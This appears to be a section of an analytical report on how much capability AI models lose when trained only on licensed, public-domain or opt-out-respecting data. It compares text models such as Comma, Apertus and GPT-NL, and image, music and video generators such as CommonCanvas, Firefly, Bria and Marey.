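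Repeating data doesn't seem to have been disastrous. Comma's average score rose by 2.7 points between 1 and 2 trillion tokens, and Llama's rose by 2.4 between its first and second versions, although Meta also changed its data and methods. But Comma's score on the hard ARC set fell by 7 points. Repetition may not be the cause, because the 2-trillion-token model processed four times as many tokens between parameter updates, and an extra 1-trillion-token run with that setting also scored lower on this test.

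### A model with nothing after 1930

OpenAI told the House of Lords committee that training only on century-old books and drawings might make an interesting experiment. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe roughly that experiment for books. They trained talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, which is in the public domain in the United States. They were interested in history and how models generalise rather than in consent, but they also trained a second model on FineWeb with the same architecture and compute. Comparing the two directly tests the strictest rule on the ladder.

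Talkie does worse on average than the other model, but about half of the gap disappears when the researchers remove questions that would make no sense in 1930. The two models perform similarly on core language understanding and arithmetic. In programming, talkie manages only one-line solutions and small edits to the example programs it is given, though its larger versions are slowly improving.

Some of the remaining gap comes from bad scanning. In a separate experiment, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on the output of conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised that to 70%. This part of the gap has nothing to do with copyright, and a developer could remove it by paying for better transcription. But better transcription would not add information about later inventions,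 such as web browsers and microwave ovens, to a book from 1925.

### The Pleias and KL3M models

Langlais and colleagues trained two small multilingual models, with 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters, on Common Corpus and found them comparable with other models of their size. This is accurate for grammar but overstates how well the models do on everything else. On MultiBLiMP, which tests whether a model rates a grammatical sentence as more likely than an ungrammatical one in many languages, the larger model scores 79.7%. Google's Gemma 3 1B scores 79.9%, and XGLM, an older multilingual model from Meta with 1.7 billion parameters, scores 71.0%.

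The other two tests involve everyday events. In XStoryCloze, the model chooses the right ending to a short story, and in XCOPA, it chooses the likelier cause or effect of an event. Both offer two options, so guessing earns 50%. The larger Pleias model scores 52.6% on XStoryCloze and 54.1% on XCOPA, while Gemma 3 scores 59.4% and 59.3%. The smaller Pleias model also trails all three of its rivals on both tests. Like Comma, the Pleias models show sound grammar but weak common sense, here in other languages and with a different corpus.

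These results are weaker evidence than Comma's because Langlais and colleagues compared their models with others of roughly the same size, not the same training budget. They report that their 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on around 5 trillion tokens, many of them repeated. *It's All Training* (2026) describes how the company's later work relies on synthetic text.

The KL3M models are narrower still. ALEA Institute's *kl3m-003-1.7b Model* (2024) belongs to the first family of language models certified by Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies models trained with permission. ALEA Institute reports that the 1.7-billion-parameter model has a perplexity of 2.00 on legal text, 9.61 on news articles and 18.25 on Wikipedia. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. Legal documents repeat many stock phrases, which makes them easier for any model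 to predict, but training almost entirely on government documents must account for some of the difference.

ALEA Institute's *kl3m-170m Model* gives a Wikipedia perplexity of 19.58 for the smallest model in the family. The model with ten times the parameters scores only 7% better, which may mean that these models are limited more by their training text than by their size. These scores don't show how KL3M compares with web-scraped models of the same budget, because perplexity depends on how a model splits words into tokens, so scores from different families aren't comparable. The controlled test by Kandpal and colleagues is a better guide, and the KL3M corpus came last in it.

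### Is it the licence or the amount of text?

Filtering by licence reduces the amount of training text and removes particular kinds of it. If the resulting model is less capable mainly because it has less text, adding almost any kind of permitted text would help, but if the loss comes from the kinds of text removed, the developer needs permission from particular people, such as bloggers or newspaper publishers.

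Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters to read reports of randomised trials and judge whether a treatment had raised an outcome, lowered it or made no significant difference. Li registered the analysis with a time stamp before testing the licence-filtered models, which rules out choosing the comparison after seeing their results. Of the 2,657 training articles, 1,431 were in the public domain or under CC BY or a full waiver of copyright, so the licence filter removed almost half of the training set. Training on the remaining articles lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 92.9%, a drop of 1.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.1), which means about a fifth more mistakes.

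The filter removed 46% of the articles, and there is no comparison with 1,431 articles drawn at random from the full set, so the 1.2-point difference could come entirely from having fewer examples. That seems the likelier explanation, because papers whose licenses forbid commercial use probably report their results in much the same way as papers whose licenses allow it. The experiment also covers only the last stage of training. Li started from Qwen3-4B-Base, whose undisclosed pretraining text may well include the excluded articles, so the figure doesn't measure how much capability a model would lose if its pretraining text were limited to permitted sources.

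A Norwegian project comes closer to separating the two effects. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) compares 7-billion-parameter models trained with and without books and newspapers controlled by publishers. The training collection without this material had 40 billion words, and the one with it had 82 billion. Both included ordinary web text, so neither model was trained only on data used with permission. Each model trained for about 256 billion tokens, or roughly three passes through the smaller collection and two through the larger. The publishers' material improved scores on 28 Norwegian tasks by an average of 6.7%.

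The researchers then took the model trained on the smaller collection and continued training it on different parts of the publishers' material, for the same number of steps each time.

| Added material | Words (billions) | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 9.0 | +6.4% |
| Non-fiction books | 12.4 | +3.2% |
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | 20.3 | +6.5% |
| Fiction | 5.3 | −1.4% |

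Non-fiction books helped half as much as newspapers, even though there was more non-fiction text, and adding them to the newspapers made almost no difference. So the kind of text matters a lot, at least in a language with little text to begin with. Some of the tasks probably favour newspapers, since they include professional reviews and quiz questions from the national broadcaster. The poor result for fiction may also partly reflect the choice of tasks, which don't include creative writing. The model trained on fiction produced more varied prose than the others.

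The amount of training text matters too. When de la Rosa and colleagues repeated the main comparison starting from Mistral 7B, a model that a French company had already trained mostly on English, the publishers' material made very little difference. They suggest that Mistral 7B may have learned from so much text already that more of any kind adds little, or that its undisclosed training data may include similar books and newspapers. Only the first explanation would be good news for a developer that limits itself to text it has permission to use and has plenty of it in other languages.

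Once the results were known, some Norwegian rights holders argued that their existing agreements didn't cover this use. The team removed about a billion words of newspaper text from the smaller collection and trained new models, which performed as well as the old ones.

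## Does honouring refusals cost less than requiring permission?

When some Norwegian rights holders objected, the researchers removed their newspapers and kept everything else. A developer can build a whole training corpus the same way, by copying the open web and leaving out sites whose owners have refused. Opt-out-respecting training, the fourth rung of the ladder, differs from a permission rule because it includes work whose owners have neither agreed nor refused. EU copyright law allows it even for commercial models.

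Honouring refusals leaves far more text than requiring an open licence. Honouring refusals removed 8% of one large web corpus in early 2025, while requiring an open licence left Kandpal and colleagues with about 14.5 billion tokens from half of Common Crawl's snapshots.

### How a developer filters for refusals

Site owners refuse crawlers through a file called robots.txt, which sits at a fixed address on their site. It names crawlers and lists the parts of the site that each should stay out of. An owner can refuse OpenAI's GPTBot, for example, and still allow search engines. An asterisk in place of a name covers every crawler. The file can't enforce these rules, so it works only with crawlers whose operators choose to obey it.

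Common Crawl obeys each site's robots.txt only as it stands on the day of the crawl. If a newspaper added a refusal in 2024, its older articles are still in the older crawls and in the corpora that developers built from them. To honour the refusal, a developer has to look up the current robots.txt of each site in the old crawl and delete the pages of every site that now refuses.

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) applied the refusals in force in January 2025 to FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb. They counted refusals aimed at all crawlers and those aimed at the crawlers of eleven organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl. This filter removed 8% of the tokens.

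The sites that lost the most pages, including the BBC, the *New York Times*, WebMD and StackExchange, were mainly about news, science, technology and health. The shares of news articles and of science and technology fell and the share of personal blogs rose, but the corpus otherwise changed little. Personal blogs are among the kinds of text the Common Pile lacks most, so an opt-out rule keeps much of the everyday text that a permission rule excludes.

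The filter works by site, so it misses copies of the same text on other sites. Fan and colleagues searched for long word-for-word matches with *New York Times* articles and found them in 0.354% of documents before filtering and 0.267% afterwards. About three quarters of the overlap survived, mostly because other sites had republished the articles. Removing those copies too would honour refusals more fully but would presumably reduce capability further.

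The site's owner also controls robots.txt, and may not be the author of the text. StackExchange disallows AI crawlers, although its users' posts carry a CC BY-SA licence and the Common Pile includes them. BioMed Central, which publishes its journals under open licences, also disallows AI crawlers. A developer who only applied the filter would lose text that its authors have licensed to everyone, and would have to get it from another source, such as the PubMed Central archive.

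### The cost in a controlled experiment

Fan and colleagues trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters on the full corpus and another on the filtered one. They call the difference in scores the data compliance gap. For a third model, they also removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not these had refused, which cut the remaining tokens by about 4%. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, so the experiment measures the effect of losing particular pages, not of having less text.

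Most of the tests are the ones Kandpal and colleagues used. The two new ones are Lambada, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, and Winogrande, in which it identifies which of two nouns a pronoun refers to.

| Test | No filter | Refusals honoured | Refusals honoured, news removed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, hard set | 34.1 | 32.8 | 35.1 | about 25 |
| ARC, easy set | 70.0 | 69.1 | 69.1 | about 25 |
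| CommonsenseQA | 20.8 | 20.2 | 20.6 | 20 |
| OpenBookQA | 27.4 | 26.0 | 25.4 | 25 |
| MMLU | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.8 | 25 |
| PIQA | 71.5 | 71.0 | 70.6 | 50 |
| SIQA | 40.4 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 33 |
| HellaSwag | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 25 |
| Lambada | 34.7 | 35.4 | 37.2 | near 0 |
| Winogrande | 52.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 | 50 |
| Reported average | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.6 | |
| Average without Winogrande | 41.4 | 41.1 | 41.4 | |

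The filtered model's average is 0.3 points higher, but only because of Winogrande, where the unfiltered model does little better than a coin toss. Without that test, the unfiltered model leads by 0.3 points. (The scores in the third column actually average 42.75, slightly more than the reported 42.6.)

Neither difference means much. Each column has only one model, so the variation between training runs is unknown, but the hard ARC questions give an idea of it. The model trained without news scores 2.3 points higher on them than the model that kept its news. Removing newspapers is unlikely to improve a model's answers to science questions, so differences of about two points on a single test are probably chance. An average over ten tests varies less, but still too much to detect a loss of a few tenths of a point.

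The results are steady enough that honouring refusals is very unlikely to reduce capability as much as requiring permission does. In the test by Kandpal and colleagues, a model trained on the Comma dataset scored 3.2 points lower on average than a model of nearly the same size trained on FineWeb, and 8.3 points lower on HellaSwag. In the test of honouring refusals, all three models score 42.0 on HellaSwag. That benchmark covers everyday activities, and the sites that explain them, such as how to ice a cake or pack a suitcase, have mostly not refused.

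Fan and colleagues' result for news is more surprising, given that adding newspapers to the Norwegian model raised its average by 6.4%. They found no drop after removing news, even on questions about political claims and facts that change over time, where newspapers should matter most. They suggest that other sites republish the articles or carry the same facts. Norwegian has far fewer such sites than English. The news removed was also a small part of FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages, whereas publishers' books and newspapers made up about half of the Norwegian corpus. The English result may therefore not hold for smaller languages.

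### Tables, altered claims and medicine

The unfiltered model did noticeably better on two of the six categories in Pinocchio, a test of factual knowledge. One covers facts from tables, lists and databases, and the other covers claims altered to mislead the model. Fan and colleagues point out that tables and lists are common on science and medical sites, and they think newspapers help a model to resist false claims. Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison used only one filtered and one unfiltered model, so the differences in these two categories could be due to chance.

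The evidence on medicine comes from a second experiment. The researchers trained models on filtered text, in one run of 100 billion tokens and another of 1.7 trillion, and restored the refused pages on one subject at a time for the last stretch of training. The restored medical sites hold about 10 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion for the news sites and 1.4 billion for mathematics and science. One test, PubMedQA, has questions about biomedical research papers, and the other covers claims about public health and science.

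| Pages restored | PubMedQA, short run | PubMedQA, long run | Health and science claims, short run | Health and science claims, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4 | 61.4 | 41.5 | 44.5 |
| News | 57.2 | 61.2 | 41.3 | 44.7 |
| Medicine | 57.0 | 63.0 | 42.1 | 46.9 |
| Mathematics and science | 56.6 | 61.6 | 41.6 | 45.6 |

In the long training run, restoring the medical pages raised the PubMedQA score by 1.6 points, to 63.0. All the PubMedQA scores are multiples of 0.2, which suggests a test of 500 questions, so the gain is about eight questions. A score of around 60% on a test that size has a standard error of about two points. The 63.0 stands out because the other three long-run scores are within 0.4 points of one another, but these models shared their first 1.6 trillion training tokens, so their scores would agree more closely than those of independently trained models.

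Restoring the medical pages slightly lowered the PubMedQA score in the short training run. It raised scores on health and science claims in both runs, by 0.6 and 2.4 points, although restoring mathematics and science pages also added 1.1 points in the long training run. Honouring refusals is more likely to make a model slightly worse at medicine than to have no effect, though the size of the effect is very uncertain. Some loss is plausible because many of the large medical sites have refused, and a model has fewer other places to learn the same facts.

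A more serious limitation of small models as evidence is that they absorb so few facts from a newspaper that removing it from the training data can barely reduce their recall. Fan and colleagues used another AI model to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions about facts in *New York Times* articles. Their unfiltered model got 28.9% right and their filtered one 27.5%, while guessing would get 25%. GPT-4o, a much larger model from OpenAI, got 89.8%. The researchers acknowledge that larger models memorise more, and that the gap may be different for them.

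### Apertus applies the filter at full scale

The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the country's national supercomputing centre have since trained much larger models on filtered text. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes these models, called Apertus, which have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and were released in September 2025. Several people who worked on the data compliance gap study also worked on Apertus.

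The Apertus developers used the same method, applying the refusals of January 2025 to web crawls from earlier years. They also removed personal information and toxic pages, and dropped post-training data whose licences didn't permit the use. They could still train on 15 trillion tokens, more than 30 times the size of the filtered Common Pile. The text covered more than 1,800 languages, and about 40% of it was not in English. The larger Apertus model used 75 times as much computation as the second Comma model, estimated by multiplying parameters by tokens.

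Hernández-Cano and colleagues call the Apertus models the strongest fully open models of their size on multilingual tests. A model is "fully open" if its developer publishes the training data and code along with it. They say Apertus also beats models whose developers release only the parameters in several settings. In their abstract, they say only that Apertus approaches the best results among fully open models.

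It's unknown how much capability Apertus lost to the filter, because nobody trained the same model on unfiltered data. Apertus also differs from its rivals in other ways that could affect its scores, including a training method that deliberately limits how well it can recite its training text. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that this method works even on passages the model has trained on 128 times, and that it doesn't harm performance on other tasks. Apertus does show that honouring the refusals of early 2025 left enough text for a 15-trillion-token budget. No permission-only corpus comes near that without heavy repetition.

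### GPT-NL, a Dutch model built on permission

The Dutch project GPT-NL follows the stricter rule, using only text it has positive permission for. This includes newspaper archives whose publishers will get a share of any revenue. The project trained its model from scratch to avoid building on one trained on text of unknown origin. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, runs GPT-NL with the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, which operates the national supercomputer. TNO's *GPT-NL* puts the project's public funding at €13.5 million.

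de Oliveira Filho, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *System Architecture Document*, describe the training, which ran from June to December 2025. The model has 26 billion parameters. They give its training total as 1.9 trillion tokens, though the four phases they list add up to 1.98 trillion.

Much of that total is repeated text. The project had 363 billion tokens when training began and 549 billion from the second phase on, of which 61 billion were Dutch. To make Dutch about a quarter of the mixture, the team trained on the Dutch text about seven times on average. Over half of the training tokens were English, drawn from a stock of 208 billion. The team rated three quarters of that stock as low or medium quality, grades it gave to sources such as badly scanned books and automatic transcripts.

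GPT-NL left Wikipedia out of its training data because of the encyclopedia's share-alike licence. In Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026), Paul Keller finds this hard to understand, arguing that share-alike terms almost certainly don't apply to a model's parameters. If he is right, the project gave up the most comprehensive body of good Dutch text unnecessarily. It did include passages that software had generated from Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database, which has no share-alike condition.

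de Oliveira Filho and colleagues tested the model after pretraining with EuroEval, a collection of benchmarks in European languages.

| Ability | Dutch | English |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a review is positive | 90 | 58 |
| Finding names in a text | 36 | 38 |
| Telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones | 19 | 17 |
| Answering questions about a passage | 51 | 66 |
| Factual knowledge | 2 | 10 |
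| Common sense (HellaSwag) | −2 | 3 |
| Summarising | 61 | 67 |

The tests differ between the two languages, so the columns aren't strictly comparable, and the scales differ between rows. For grammar, knowledge and common sense, guessing scores about 0 and a perfect score is 100. The Dutch model does no better than chance on knowledge and common sense in Dutch.

The test format may explain some of this. In these tasks, the model has to reply with the letter of the right answer, which the TNO team singles out as a problem. A pretrained model that hasn't learned the format will score near zero whatever it knows. The same model probably has some common sense, because it got about 80% in English on PIQA, a test of practical tasks. That is slightly above the scores of the web-scraped 7-billion-parameter models that Kandpal and colleagues tested.

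Post-training should fix the format, but the team's early attempts had mixed results. They trained GPT-NL and the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which was built on web-scraped data, on the same instructions and had another AI model grade the answers. OLMo 2 was only marginally better, although it had been pretrained on about six times as much text. But the test questions came from the same sources as the training instructions. On EuroEval, the tuned versions of GPT-NL showed "widespread underperformance", particularly on reasoning and knowledge.

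### How much of GPT-NL's weakness is due to its data rule?

Edwin Rijgersberg, who led the Forensic Institute's part of the project until September 2025, drew attention to the pretraining scores in a June 2026 blog post. According to Keller, he compared them with those of GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and Mistral Small 3.2, a newer European model, on Dutch tests of grammar, reading comprehension, factual knowledge and summarising. At least two of the three beat GPT-NL on every measure, though none was aimed particularly at Dutch.

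Rijgersberg repeatedly blames the restrictive data policy. He says the project has under 55 billion tokens of Dutch text, somewhat less than the team's own tables show, and notes that version 3.0 of the HPLT web corpus has more than 150 billion.

Those three models don't test the policy well, because none was trained only on text whose owners hadn't refused. Keller therefore added the pretrained Apertus-8B, which beat GPT-NL on all four measures. On factual knowledge it scored 41.46, about the same as GPT-3.5, while GPT-NL scored 2. Keller concludes that GPT-NL's voluntary restrictions limit its performance, rather than copyright compliance as such.

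He grants that the experiment isn't controlled. Apertus-8B has less than a third of GPT-NL's parameters but trained on more than seven times as many tokens, so it used about 2.3 times as much computation as well as having a looser data rule. These two differences are connected, because GPT-NL was already repeating its text and would have gained less from a longer run than Apertus did.

The GPT-NL scores predate instruction tuning, but this matters less because the Apertus-8B scores also come from a pretrained model. Apertus may have learned to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter from the many quizzes and practice exams on the web, which municipal records don't contain. That would be a real weakness of GPT-NL's data, but an easy one to fix.

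The Comma models are a better reason to doubt that the permission rule explains the result. The second one has roughly a quarter of GPT-NL's parameters and trained on about as many tokens. It scored 49.8% on the English MMLU, which is about 33 on the scale where guessing earns 0. GPT-NL scored 2 on the Dutch version and 10 on an English test of knowledge about life in the UK. Permission-only training evidently doesn't have to result in such low scores on knowledge tests.

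The scarcity of Dutch text doesn't fully explain GPT-NL's poor scores either, because the model trained on over a trillion tokens of English and did badly on knowledge in English too. Differences in method could also matter. Unlike the Dutch team, Kandpal and colleagues accepted share-alike text, so they had Wikipedia and StackExchange. They also based their mixture on small trial models, whereas the Dutch team graded whole datasets by hand and used the grades only in the last phase. GPT-NL's scores probably reflect the permission rule, restrictions beyond what permission requires, a small budget and choices about the mixture. Nobody has run the experiments that would separate these effects.

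Keller goes further and says that refusing data the law allows "produces a model that cannot compete". One weak model is not enough evidence for such a general claim. Open Future also advocates replacing the right to refuse with a levy on AI companies, and the failure of a permission-based project helps its case. Keller's narrower point is better supported. Apertus-8B shows that a developer can honour refusals and still produce a smaller model that performs respectably in a language it wasn't built for.

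### What TNO wants from the model

TNO describes its aims as Dutch control over the technology, openness about how the model works, protection of personal data and fair dealing with the people who supplied the text. The model is intended for summarising, simplifying official language and answering questions about documents that the user provides. TNO did not set out to match the leading chatbots. IO+'s *GPT-NL opens up* (2026) reports that Saskia Lensink, the product manager, has argued that "good enough" might be exactly what Europe needs.

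TNO (2026) said in its February progress report that GPT-NL already summarised better than older models such as "ChatGPT-3", presumably meaning GPT-3, from 2020. But Keller takes GPT-NL's summarising score of 61 to be the practical floor, which a small model reaches without being able to summarise properly. The score measures how close a summary is in meaning to a reference text, and almost any fluent Dutch on the right subject does fairly well. The two claims could both be true, because GPT-3 is easy to outperform.

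De Oliveira Filho and colleagues tested GPT-NL and Meta's Llama 3.1 on tasks that involve finding and combining information in a long text. With 4,096 tokens of text, GPT-NL averaged 80% and Llama 95%. With 16,384 tokens, they averaged 70% and 92%. The team used a version of GPT-NL from before the end of pretraining, but still described its results as very inferior to those of leading models. These results are more worrying than the knowledge scores because the model is meant to do this kind of work. The data rule is also a less obvious explanation here, since the project has plenty of long documents, such as parliamentary papers and court rulings.

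Post-training data is also scarce. TNO pays people to write instructions and answers in Dutch. In slides from March 2026, GPT-NL (2026) reported about 10,000 examples, with a target of 15,000. It described this as "quite small" and mentioned that the writers found simplification difficult.

The model was in closed testing in mid-2026, with five public-sector organisations as the first customers and wider availability planned for the second half of the year. In June, El Boujdaini and Kathmann (2026) proposed in *Motie van de leden El Boujdaini en Kathmann* that parliament ask the government to become a launch customer. By November, the newspaper publisher DPG Media was trying out the model in its newsroom. TNO offers the parameters under a controlled licence instead of as an open download, so that it knows who has them and can tell users when, for example, a supplier withdraws its data. An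 open download would, however, let outsiders test whether the model has improved since December 2025.

### Why the cost may rise as more sites refuse

The near-zero gap that Fan and colleagues measured reflects refusals as of January 2025, which had been rising quickly. They traced the robots.txt files of the most affected sites back to 2016 and found that a few blocked the crawler of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, as early as 2021. OpenAI's crawler began to appear in the files in mid-2023, and the crawlers of several other large companies had appeared by mid-2024. An audit led by Shayne Longpre found that refusals covered 5% to 7% of the tokens in three major web corpora in April 2024. The 8% for FineWeb-Edu nine months later is consistent with a further rise, although it comes from a different corpus.

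The capability loss probably won't grow in proportion to the refusals, because a model loses a fact only when every site that carries it has refused. If we assume for simplicity that each site refuses independently with the same probability *p*, a fact that appears on *k* sites disappears with probability *p* to the power *k*.

| Share of sites that refuse | Facts on one site lost | Facts on three sites lost | Facts on five sites lost |
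|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8% | 0.05% | 0.0003% |
| 30% | 30% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 22% | 8% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 59% |

At 8%, the model loses almost no facts published on more than a couple of sites, which fits the flat scores on general knowledge. The facts it loses have a single source, and small models hardly learn those anyway. Between 60% and 90%, the model starts to lose widely published facts too, so an experiment at 8% gives little evidence of what would happen at 60%.

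Publishers in the same field tend to refuse together because they face the same legal and commercial pressures, so a subject can become scarce while the overall share of sites refusing is still low. Medicine may be an early case. Fan and colleagues think that smaller publishers have so far made up for the large ones that refused. To test what would happen if the smaller ones refused too, they removed the 1,158 news publishers. This had little effect, but the corpus still contained blogs and aggregators that repeat the news. If those also refused, the corpus would lose the copies as well as the originals. A hosting company could cause this quickly by turning on refusals for all its customers.

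Losing sources should affect larger models sooner, because they can learn facts that appear only once or twice. But Fan and colleagues report that the gaps on Pinocchio mostly shrank in the longer run, perhaps because a model that trains for longer sees more of the remaining sources. The medical gap grew, so longer training doesn't reliably shrink the gaps.

How much text a developer loses also depends heavily on whether it applies refusals to old crawls. A developer that obeys robots.txt only at the time of the crawl keeps everything Common Crawl collected before the owners changed their minds, and mainly loses new text. The Apertus team gave up the old text too. Either way, some pages will stay available because their sites are abandoned and nobody will update the robots.txt files. If active sites keep refusing, abandoned text will make up a growing share of what an opt-out rule leaves,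 and it will get older every year.

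## Is the cost different for images, music and video?

Developers of image and music models can buy permission in bulk. A stock library offers pictures from thousands of photographers under standard contracts, and Universal, Sony and Warner control much of the world's recorded music. Nobody holds comparable rights over text such as recipe blogs and forum posts, and the GPT-NL team had to collect its Dutch text from many separate suppliers.

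The startup Klay signed agreements with all three major music companies in November 2025. Music Business Worldwide's *UMG, Sony and Warner strike licensing deals with new AI music platform* reports that the deals also cover the companies' publishing arms, which matters because a song and a recording of it have separate copyrights. Klay can now train on millions of recordings, according to Moderelli's *Major Labels Announce Deal with AI Music Startup* (2025).

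For images, contracts bring in far more material than open licences do.

| Collection | What it admits | Images |
|---|---|---|
| PD12M | Public domain and full waivers of copyright | 12.4 million |
| CommonCatalog, commercial part | Creative Commons licences that allow commercial use and adaptation | 26.2 million |
| CommonCatalog, whole | The same, plus licences that forbid commercial use | 67.0 million |
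| Adobe's Firefly Image Model 5 | Contracts, open licences, public domain, some AI-made images | More than 1 billion |
| LAION-2B | The open web | About 2 billion |

The smallest of these image collections, described in Open Future's *PD12M* (2024), draws on Wikimedia Commons, museums and the nature site iNaturalist. Adobe's collection is about half the size of LAION-2B, the web collection used to train the image model Stable Diffusion 2. By contrast, the filtered Common Pile is only about one-eightieth the size of Qwen3's training text.

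### CommonCanvas, the early controlled case

An image generator learns from captioned pictures. Software adds noise to each picture, and the model learns to remove it, using the caption as a guide. The trained model can then produce a new picture from pure noise and a new caption. *CommonCanvas* (Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can be trained this way on Creative Commons photographs alone.

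CommonCatalog contains 67 million photographs from Flickr whose licences allow adaptation. The paper that introduced it calls all of them openly licensed, but only 26 million allow commercial use, which the Open Definition requires.

Fewer than a third of the photographs came with any text, and that was often just a title or a web address, so the researchers had an existing model, BLIP-2, write all the captions. BLIP-2 had learned from 400 million web images. So had the component that turns a user's request into numbers for CommonCanvas, and that component also learned from LAION data. The photographers' licences therefore cover the pictures but not everything the system learned from. Gokaslan and colleagues argue that little protected material gets through, because a caption keeps so little of a picture. For example, BLIP-2 described Snoopy as "a black and white cartoon dog with black ears".

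The researchers first tested whether 67 million images were enough by training copies of Stable Diffusion 2 on random samples of LAION. Automatic scores, which compare the statistics of generated and real pictures, stayed about the same from 1.1 billion images down to 10 million and worsened only at 1 million. The researchers suspect that the model, with 865 million parameters, is too small to benefit from more images. A larger model might need more, and automatic scores can miss differences that people notice.

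In the human test, raters saw a prompt and two pictures, one from CommonCanvas and one from Stable Diffusion 2, and chose the better picture. They preferred the small CommonCanvas model 37% of the time when it was trained only on the images licensed for commercial use, and 38% when it was trained on all 67 million. More than doubling the number of photographs therefore made almost no difference, which is consistent with the result for the LAION samples.

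The paper emphasises that a larger CommonCanvas model did about as well as Stable Diffusion 2. But that model had roughly three times as many parameters as Stable Diffusion 2 and was trained on the full collection, including pictures whose licences bar commercial use. The test included no large model trained only on the 26 million commercially usable pictures. The paper also calls the two models "statistically equivalent", although it found only that the difference in preference was not statistically significant.

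The small models are therefore the better evidence of capability cost, and they did clearly worse than the model they were compared with. It is harder to judge how much of the gap comes from the licence, because the paper is inconsistent about which model that was. In some places it is the public Stable Diffusion 2, and in others it is the team's own copy, trained on 90 million LAION images. The team's copy would be a much fairer comparison, since both models would have had similar amounts of data and training.

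Captions also account for part of the loss. CommonCanvas scored worse than Stable Diffusion 2 on faces, paintings and general photography in tests that used captions from the web. Training on LAION's own pictures with new captions from BLIP-2 also lowered scores sharply on these tests, but not on a test with captions written by people. A developer could fix this part of the loss without licensing more images.

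### Firefly and Bria

Adobe sells Firefly as safe for commercial use. Adobe's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which EU law requires, says that Image Model 5 was trained on licensed pictures and video, the permissively licensed OpenImages collection, and public-domain images picked from sites such as Flickr. Adobe says it didn't run a crawler or rely on the EU's text-and-data-mining exception. It also bought data from unnamed intermediaries, so outsiders can't check the rights to that data.

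The best-known dispute concerns pictures made by other AI models. The Decoder, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reports that about 5% of Firefly's training images were AI-generated, some of them by Midjourney, a rival whose methods Adobe had contrasted with its own. They came from Adobe Stock, where contributors had uploaded them for sale. Creative Bloq adds that many such images carry artists' names in their metadata. Adobe may have had a valid contract with every uploader, but the artists whose work trained Midjourney were not party to those contracts.

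Adobe still considers AI-generated pictures from Adobe Stock contributors for training Firefly. Its Firefly FAQ for Adobe Stock announced a bonus in September 2026 for contributors whose work it had considered for training over the previous year, and lists "Generative AI content" among the eligible kinds. The EU summary discloses synthetic images that Adobe made with Firefly and an internal model, but gives no figure for those that contributors uploaded. If the uploaded images improve Firefly, its quality overstates what a developer can achieve using only pictures made by people who agreed to the use of their work.

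Good independent evidence of Firefly's quality is scarce. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* listed 165 models in late September 2026, none of them Firefly models. Tom's Guide's *I tested Adobe Firefly vs Midjourney with 7 prompts* informally compared an older version. The reviewer preferred Midjourney for detail on one prompt and found the results surprisingly similar on another. Adobe (2025) has also added Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image to the Firefly app, which suggests that some customers want something Adobe's own model doesn't provide. Adobe's account of Firefly's training data doesn't cover Google's model, so a picture made in the Firefly app may not come from a model trained on licensed data.

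Bria, which also markets its image generators as trained on licensed pictures, does appear in the Artificial Analysis ranking. Artificial Analysis shows people two pictures made from the same prompt, without naming the models, and converts their votes into Elo ratings. A model rated *d* points below another should win 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) of the votes between them. Bria's best-rated model, from October 2025, has 880 points.

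| Opponent | Released | Rating | Share of votes Bria's model should win |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | September 2026 | 1195 | 14% |
| Google's Nano Banana Pro | November 2025 | 1100 | 22% |
| Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 [dev] | November 2025 | 1000 | 33% |
| Midjourney v7 Alpha | April 2025 | 878 | 50% |
| Microsoft's MAI Image 1 | November 2025 | 864 | 52% |
| Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 2.1 | December 2022 | 548 | 87% |

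Bria is well behind the leaders but level with Midjourney's model from six months earlier and with Microsoft's first attempt. These gaps reflect budgets and methods as well as data. Bria's previous model, released three months earlier, has 704 points, 176 fewer than the current one. That gain probably came more from model design than from new licences, though Bria hasn't shown how much each contributed.

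On the same scale, CommonCanvas's 37% of votes corresponds to a deficit of about 90 points. Bria's model scores more than 300 points above a close relative of the model CommonCanvas lost to. Three years of better methods have improved image generators by far more than that deficit. Models trained on web-scraped images have had the same improvements, so a developer restricted to licensed pictures may still trail its rivals by as much as before.

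### Marey

Moonvalley, a startup whose founders include former Google DeepMind researchers, makes the video generator Marey for film studios and released it to the public in July 2025. VentureBeat describes Marey as trained only on owned and licensed material. Moonvalley's chief executive, Naeem Talukdar, told SiliconANGLE (2025) that he believes Marey is on par with existing models or better. SiliconANGLE points out that licensed footage is less diverse.

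For video, the claim that training only on permitted data doesn't reduce capability rests on the word of a company that sells such a model, and no independent comparison seems to exist that would settle it. Models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Kling and Google hold the top places in Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*. Firefly's video training is also hard to assess, because Adobe's summary gives only a range of 10,000 to 1 million hours for the amount of footage.

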